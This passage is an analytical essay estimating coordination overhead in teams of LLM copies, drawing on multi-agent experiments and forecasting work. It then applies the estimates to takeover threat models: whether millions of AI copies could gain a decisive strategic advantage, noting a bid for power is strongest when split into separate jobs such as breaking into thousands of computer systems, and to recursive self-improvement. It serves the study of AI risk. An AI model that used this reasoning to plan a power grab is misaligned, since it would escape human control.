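Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs. In 37 percent, a copy answered too early; in 30 percent, the copies ended without agreement; and in 29 percent, a copy that had all the data made a calculation error. Some runs fell into more than one category. A central collector suited the easy problems but worsened results on the hardest ones because it received more than it could handle.

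Success fell sharply as teams grew from 20 to 100 copies, but a count of messages per copy would suggest that coordination took nearly constant effort. The summary figures for DeepSeek-V3.1 imply that each copy sent about 14 messages at both sizes. For GPT-OSS-120B, the number rose only from 17 to 24. A measure of overhead is therefore incomplete unless the work gets done equally well at each size.

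An ordinary program could solve all of these problems perfectly, and a real collective would presumably use one to sort a list. The problems are useful because they have exact answers and known communication needs. Business decisions and engineering plans have neither, and no ordinary program could produce them.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of the same small Llama model choose among four candidates. The evidence they all saw favored a wrong candidate, and the evidence for the right one was divided among them. A single copy with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5 percent of the time, using 777 tokens. Five copies debating with divided evidence used 23,604 tokens, about 30 times as many, and chose correctly 18.2 percent of the time, less than the 25 percent expected from picking at random.

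The main reason was that the copies didn't tell each other what they knew. Every copy mentioned all of its private evidence in only 6 percent of cases. They started with the same majority view and mostly repeated it. When the experimenter replaced their messages with messages about unrelated cases, accuracy rose to 24.8 percent, presumably because the copies no longer reinforced each other's mistake.

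These models date from 2025 or earlier, and some are very small. Stronger models would probably share more of the relevant facts and make fewer calculation errors, but general ability may not be enough. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, which covers eight widely used models including OpenAI's o3, reports that more capable models were not reliably more cooperative, even when helping had no downside for them and they were instructed to help. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang estimates that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job.

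For a collective of copies, the simplest remedy is often to give one copy all the information. In that experiment, a single copy reached 92.5 percent accuracy using 777 tokens, which was better than any committee. This stops working when the evidence doesn't fit in one context or when a single instance can't use all of it well. A very large collective would constantly reach both limits.

### Is there a best team size?

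Kim and colleagues tested larger teams of up to nine agents, using two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. Decentralized teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model when working alone, did best with fewer.

They also fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows with the number of agents to the power of 1.72, so doubling a team multiplies its turns by 3.3. By this formula, a team of ten would need 157 turns for a job that takes one agent about seven. But they fitted the curve to averages for different kinds of team, so part of the apparent effect of size comes from differences in how the teams were organized. With three agents, an independent team took 11.4 turns and a decentralized one took 26.1. For a million agents doing the same job, the formula gives 60 billion turns, which is not a reliable forecast.

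Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested a wider range, from 1 to 32 agents. The agents, all instances of Kimi K2 with roles such as product manager, architect and engineer, built eight small web applications. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, which Wu and colleagues call the optimal size, and then rose.

Tokens per agent is a poor measure of efficiency because the customer wants an application and doesn't care how many agents built it. Suppose one agent builds it with 80,000 tokens and eight agents build the same thing with 160,000. Tokens per agent fall from 80,000 to 20,000, although the application now takes twice as many tokens. Wu and colleagues found this pattern, with total tokens rising at every increase in team size. If the results were equally good, a single agent was the most efficient choice for all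 eight applications.

The low point does show where token use starts to grow faster than the number of agents. Suppose a project takes F tokens however many agents there are, plus c for each agent, plus d times the square of their number. Tokens per agent are then

F / n + c + dn,

which is lowest when n = √(F / d). If F is 64,000 and d is 1,000, the low point is at eight agents. A project with four times as much fixed work has its low point at 16, even if the agents coordinate exactly as before. The figure of eight is therefore partly a fact about small web applications, and a larger project could have a very different one.

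Larger teams may still be worthwhile if they finish sooner or produce something better. Wu and colleagues note that tokens per agent measures neither speed nor quality, and they measure both in a separate comparison of a system they designed. The system is based on Fred Brooks's idea of a surgical team. Specialists report to a coordinator and contact each other only when their parts depend on one another.

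On five web applications, this system completed 84 percent of the required functions, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, an earlier system that also gives agents different roles. It called the model 10 times to MetaGPT's 15, but used four times as many tokens because each specialist wrote much more. Better coordination doesn't fully explain the higher completion rate, since a system that writes more code has more chances to include the required functions.

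The surgical team's advantage almost disappears against Claude Code, which Wu and colleagues treat as a single agent. The team completed 85.7 percent of the functions, compared with 82.0 percent for Claude Code, and used about 2 percent more tokens and 34 percent more time. A difference of under 4 points on five applications is weak evidence for either side. The token counts also contain at least one error, because both systems supposedly wrote more than 850 lines of working code with 1,174 tokens in total, barely more than one token per line.

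### Paying for reliability

Agent teams use some of their turns to check work, and this does catch mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, centralized teams, which had an orchestrator to check and direct the work, succeeded 46.3 percent of the time, compared with 37.0 percent for independent teams. The centralized teams took 2.4 times as many turns as the independent ones. But a single agent succeeded 46.6 percent of the time with a quarter of the centralized teams' turns, so the orchestrator had mostly repaired the damage done by dividing the work.

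Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones. These factors are estimates of the additional work that errors caused along the way, not of the increase in wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63 percent of tasks and single agents on 53 percent, so the teams' failure rate was 1.2 times as high.

Voting also uses many tokens, but it isn't coordination, since a lone instance could solve a problem five times and take the most common answer. If every step takes five attempts, four fifths of the tokens go to repetition, whether there are ten instances or a million.

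The number of votes per step has to grow with the length of the job, because one uncorrected error can spoil everything that follows. Suppose each attempt at a step is right 90 percent of the time, attempts fail independently, and the majority decides. With 15 attempts per step, a job of 1,000 steps has a 97 percent chance of finishing without an error. A job of a million steps is 1,000 times as long but needs only about twice as many attempts per step, 29, for a 98 percent chance.

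Real attempts by the same model don't fail independently. If all of Choi and colleagues' questions had been equally hard and each attempt had an independent 67 percent chance of being right, a vote of five would have been right at least 79 percent of the time, but it was right 74.7 percent of the time. Additional votes help least where the attempts tend to make the same mistake, so the million-step example would need many more votes per step, or no number of votes would be enough.

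Mixing different models has helped little so far. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama with a Qwen model, which made their errors less alike, but voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web search tasks. The decentralized teams did 2 points better than teams using only the stronger model, and the centralized ones did 12.6 points worse.

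## Estimating the overhead of a very large AI collective

An estimate for a million copies has to rely on small-team measurements, arithmetic and a lot of guesswork. With the middle values below, a million copies would do the work of about 760,000 if their tasks were independent and 400,000 if they shared a project that divides well. If they all worked on one tightly connected problem, they might do the work of only a few thousand.

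### The four deductions

This section measures overhead as a share of the computing time of AI chips. Suppose an operator has enough chips to run a million instances around the clock. The estimate excludes electricity for cooling, because it uses no chip time, and the cost of training the model. Results are in equivalent instances, where one equivalent instance is the output of an instance that spends all its time on the work itself.

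We first subtract machine support, because some chips are broken or waiting for demand. This step is unnecessary if the estimate starts from a million instances that are already running. We then subtract the time supervisors spend assigning work and reading reports, and the time workers spend on briefings and messages. Finally, we subtract the time spent checking results or repeating work that another instance has already done.

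Each loss is a share of what the earlier losses left, so multiplying the remaining shares gives the correct result. If the losses are 10, 10, 30 and 30 percent, the share left is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 40 percent. Adding the losses would give only 20 percent left.

The table gives low, middle and high losses for independent tasks, such as answering separate customers, and for divisible projects, such as building a large software system in separate modules.

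| Loss at each step (low / middle / high) | Independent tasks | Divisible project |
|---|---|---|
| Machine support | 5% / 10% / 30% | 5% / 10% / 30% |
| Supervision | 0.1% / 1% / 10% | 1% / 10% / 20% |
| Briefing and communication | 1% / 5% / 20% | 10% / 30% / 60% |
| Checking and duplicated work | 2% / 10% / 50% | 10% / 30% / 50% |
| Share left for the work | 92% / 76% / 25% | 76% / 40% / 11% |

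All the values for machine support are guesses. The values for supervision are calculated from the span s, since supervisors make up about 1/s of a hierarchy. The spans are also guesses: 1,000, 100 and 10 for independent tasks, and 100, 10 and 5 for the project.

For independent tasks, the communication losses assume a 1,000-token briefing in jobs that take 100,000, 20,000 and 5,000 tokens, which are also guesses. For the project, the low value is a guess. The middle value is close to the share of tokens in a five-copy debate, one third, that went mostly to reading messages. The high value is close to the share of turns spent on communication in Kim and colleagues' decentralized and centralized teams, which was 56 to 59 percent. The high value is pessimistic because those turns included some supervision and checking, which the table deducts separately.

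The values for checking independent tasks are guesses, and the high one means that a second instance redoes every job. For the project, the low and high values of 10 and 50 percent are also guesses, but the middle value has a little support. Kim and colleagues report that more than one agent performed 41 percent of subtasks in centralized teams. If exactly two agents performed each of those, the repeats made up 0.41 / 1.41, or 29 percent, of the work. But they also define the same figure as the similarity between agents' outputs, which would be much weaker evidence of wasted effort.

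The low and high results come from setting every input to its best or worst value at the same time, so the likely range is narrower.

### Using measured overheads instead

For the divisible project, the overheads measured in those experiments can replace the last three steps in the table, because they already include supervision, messages, checking and repeated work. Of the turns centralized teams used, 74 percent were beyond what a single agent needed, or about 68 percent if measured in tokens. After a 10 percent deduction for machine support, 23 to 29 percent of the computing is left. Deducting the table's supervision and checking as well would count them twice and leave only 15 to 18 percent.

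The table's middle result, 40 percent, therefore assumes that a large collective would be better organized than those teams. One reason to expect this is that the experimental jobs took a single agent only about seven turns, so any briefing was a large part of the effort, while an instance in a big project could work much longer between messages. But the teams had at most four members and no layers of management. If these differences roughly cancel, 25 percent is a better estimate than 40.

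### What parallel researchers are worth

If a million instances worked on one connected problem, such as finding a better way to train a model, their work would constantly overlap. The steps above handle this overlap badly because nobody knows what percentage to deduct when a million copies keep having the same idea. The forecasters' formula, N^λ, works better because its exponent covers both duplicated discoveries and coordination. It therefore replaces every step except machine support.

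Published values differ a lot. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate coding and then research, uses a default of 0.5 for coding labor. The most pessimistic value comes from the discussion of the Alignment Forum post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | 50 times as many workers | A million compared with one | Gain from doubling |
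|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A reply to *Slow corporations* | 4.8 times | 250 times | 32% |
| 0.5 | AI Futures Project | 7.1 times | 1,000 times | 41% |
| 0.6 | Forethought's middle estimate | 10 times | 4,000 times | 52% |
| 0.74 | Implied by *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 18 times | 27,500 times | 67% |
| 1 | No penalty | 50 times | 1,000,000 times | 100% |

After machine support, exponents of 0.74, 0.6 and 0.4 turn the million instances into about 27,000, 3,700 and 220 equivalent instances.

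These results apply the exponent all the way down to a single researcher, which is probably too pessimistic. With an exponent of 0.4, a laboratory of 1,000 people would make only 16 times as much progress as one of its members working alone. Suppose instead that a group of 1,000 loses nothing and an exponent of 0.6 applies only to growth beyond that. The million instances would then be worth about 59,000, or 6 percent of the original number instead of 0.4 percent.

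The exponent could also fall as the group grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests, crediting Trammell, that a growing population of AI researchers might parallelize the easiest tasks first and leave harder ones for later. If the exponent were 0.6 up to 1,000 researchers and 0.4 after that, a million researchers would be worth 1,000 instead of 4,000.

### Disputes over the penalty

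*Slow corporations* describes a hypothetical company with 50 times as many workers as an ordinary AI company, all of them as good as the best human researchers and 50 times as fast. This corresponds to about 200,000 AI copies. The post gives a best guess that such a company would make algorithmic progress about 20 times as fast. One commenter preferred an estimate of 10 times, because 1,000 research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and because the work of managing and combining their research plausibly grows faster than the number of groups.

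The reply was that even with an exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would make the work go about 5 times as fast. Its writer called 0.4 about the harshest penalty they had heard of and believed it came from studies of software engineering, which is weak support for a number that affects the estimate so much. The writer also thought AIs might coordinate notably better than people.

Even at 0.4, the imaginary company has 50 × 4.8, or about 240 times as much effective labor, since the penalty doesn't apply to the extra speed. A guess of 10 or 20 times is far lower, so it allows for large losses from other limits. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times faster. The main conclusion was that computing power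 for experiments would probably be the bottleneck. That limit isn't coordination overhead, because a single very fast researcher would have to wait for the same experiments.

At the other extreme, *Rebooting the singularity* defends the possibility of very rapid AI progress, and one of its authors argues that research effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies. He compares copying a talented engineer, Ava, with hiring more engineers. The copies bring no new training or background, he says, but engineers can retrain, and a company that keeps hiring eventually has to accept weaker candidates. A critic replies that a few Avas would be fine, but a large company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots.

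The hiring comparison is good evidence that a copy contributes as much effort as a new employee. It doesn't show that a million employees would make progress a million times as fast as one, so it is compatible with an exponent well below 1.

Historical data can't easily settle the matter. In the standard growth model, technology grows at λg/β, where g is the growth rate of research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 4 percent annual growth in researchers and 1.25 percent growth in productivity across the economy, which makes λ/β about 0.31. That ratio fits a λ of 1 with a β of 3.2, or a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.6, but a sudden tenfold increase in researchers would at first speed up progress 10 times under the first pair and 3.2 times under the second.

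### Which input matters most

| Equivalent instances from a million | Low overhead | Middle | High overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks | 920,000 | 760,000 | 250,000 |
| Divisible project | 760,000 | 400,000 | 110,000 |
| One connected problem | 27,000 | 3,700 | 220 |

The kind of work matters far more than any single step. The middle value for output is about 200 times higher for independent tasks than for one connected problem. Kim and colleagues found large differences between tasks even in small teams. Averaged over all tasks and team structures, teams did 0.3 percent worse than one agent, but the 95 percent interval ran from 59 percent worse to 77 percent better.

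For the divisible project, communication affects the result most. Lowering it from its high to its low value, with the other inputs at their middle values, raises the share left from 23 to 51 percent. The same change raises the share from 28 to 51 percent for checking and duplicated work, from 31 to 42 for machine support, and from 35 to 44 for supervision. Supervision has the smallest effect here, although complaints about human bureaucracy focus mostly on the number of managers.

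For the connected problem, the exponent dominates everything else. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.74 increases the value of a million researchers about 110-fold.

An operator could avoid some of this penalty by running fewer instances faster. With an exponent of 0.6, 20,000 instances at 50 times normal speed produce about 19,000 times the output of one normal-speed instance, nearly five times as much as a million instances at normal speed. This may not be possible, because a chip's memory speed limits how fast one instance can generate text.

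### When overhead sets a limit

With an overhead of 80 percent, a million instances do the work of 200,000 that have no overhead. If the overhead stays at 80 percent as the collective grows, ten million instances do the work of two million. Each unit of work takes five times as much computing as it would without overhead, but the operator can always get more work done by adding chips.

Total output can keep growing without limit even as rising overhead approaches 100 percent. With an exponent of 0.6, output rises by 52 percent each time the collective doubles in size. Output stops growing only if each doubling cuts the useful share in half, which in the example would mean 90 percent overhead at two million instances and 95 percent at four million.

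Trammell's limit on how many researchers current methods can absorb would have this effect, but the limit can rise. If methods of dividing and combining research improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the limit never matters.

Splitting a collective into separate groups is another way to avoid a ceiling on output. In the earlier example of writers who shared an editor, 100 writers produced 50 times as much as one writer, but a million who also had to keep their pages consistent produced no more than one. If the million were split into 10,000 groups, each with its own editor and its own book, they would produce 500,000 times as much as one writer. If a fifth of that output went to keeping the books compatible with each other, they would still produce 400,000 times as much.

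This works only if there are 10,000 books worth writing. If the collective needs one particular book, the groups will write 10,000 versions of it and the operator will keep one. The extra versions still help if most attempts fail and they differ enough from one another.

### What this means for a decisive advantage

Karnofsky comes close to claiming that numbers alone could provide a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead so large that rivals could not stop whoever holds it.

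Human opponents have a tail too, so the fair comparison is between each side's strength after overhead. Karnofsky's several hundred million copies outnumber US military personnel by more than 100 to 1. If the copies keep 20 percent of their strength and the military keeps 25 percent, the ratio falls only to 80 to 1. For the two sides to be equal, the copies' share would have to fall to 0.25 percent. The 25 percent is an armored brigade's share of the people needed to field it, which is different from a share of useful computing, so the comparison shows only how large the overhead would have to be to offset the copies' advantage in numbers.

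On a connected problem, the same exponent might apply to both sides. A 100-to-1 advantage in numbers would then be worth about 16 to 1 with an exponent of 0.6, or 6 to 1 with 0.4. If both sides have already reached a ceiling on the work, the extra copies add nothing, and the copies would need to be faster or cleverer to win.

The argument from numbers is therefore strongest when a bid for power splits into many separate jobs, such as running thousands of businesses or breaking into thousands of unrelated computer systems, and much weaker when the bid is one complicated plan.

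Some arguments for a decisive advantage rely on growth instead, with AI researchers improving the algorithms that run them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would keep accelerating without more computing power or human labor. In a common version of the growth model, the rate at which algorithms improve is

rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1 − β),

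where L is research labor and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. If doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, L grows in proportion to A, and the rate grows as A^(1 + λ − β). Percentage growth then accelerates only if λ is larger than β. With a β of 0.5, an exponent of 0.6 gives acceleration and 0.4 gives a slowdown.

Cunningham and colleagues allow these values to change, so growth could accelerate for a while and then slow as additional copies became less useful. Using existing data, they estimate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent. They report that the effect has been growing and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold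 soon.

### How the estimate could be wrong

The calculation treats overhead as lost output, but much of a tail makes the rest of the force more effective. Kim and colleagues' centralized teams had a large overhead but still succeeded 81 percent more often than a single agent on the financial tasks.

Going from teams of four to a million takes about 18 doublings, so small errors in the trend compound. A useful share that starts at 25 percent ends at about 10 percent if it shrinks by 5 percent of its value with each doubling, and at about 4 percent if it shrinks by 10 percent. Nobody knows which trend is right, or whether there is a single trend. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which the benefit of adding agents rose and then leveled off, and another that found no significant universal pattern.

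Newer models may also coordinate very differently from the ones in these experiments. With the same financial tasks and centralized organization, the reported gain over a single agent was 70 percent for OpenAI's models, 128 percent for Anthropic's and 164 percent for Google's. These numbers are rough, since they are hard to reconcile with the overall gain of 81 percent, but the choice of model seems to matter a great deal.

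A commenter on *Slow corporations* points out that today's methods of AI development suit today's ratio of researchers to computing power, and that the industry adapted gradually as computing power grew more than ten-million-fold. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would at first organize them with methods designed for a few thousand people, so its overhead in the first month could be much higher than that of a company that had grown to that size over several years.
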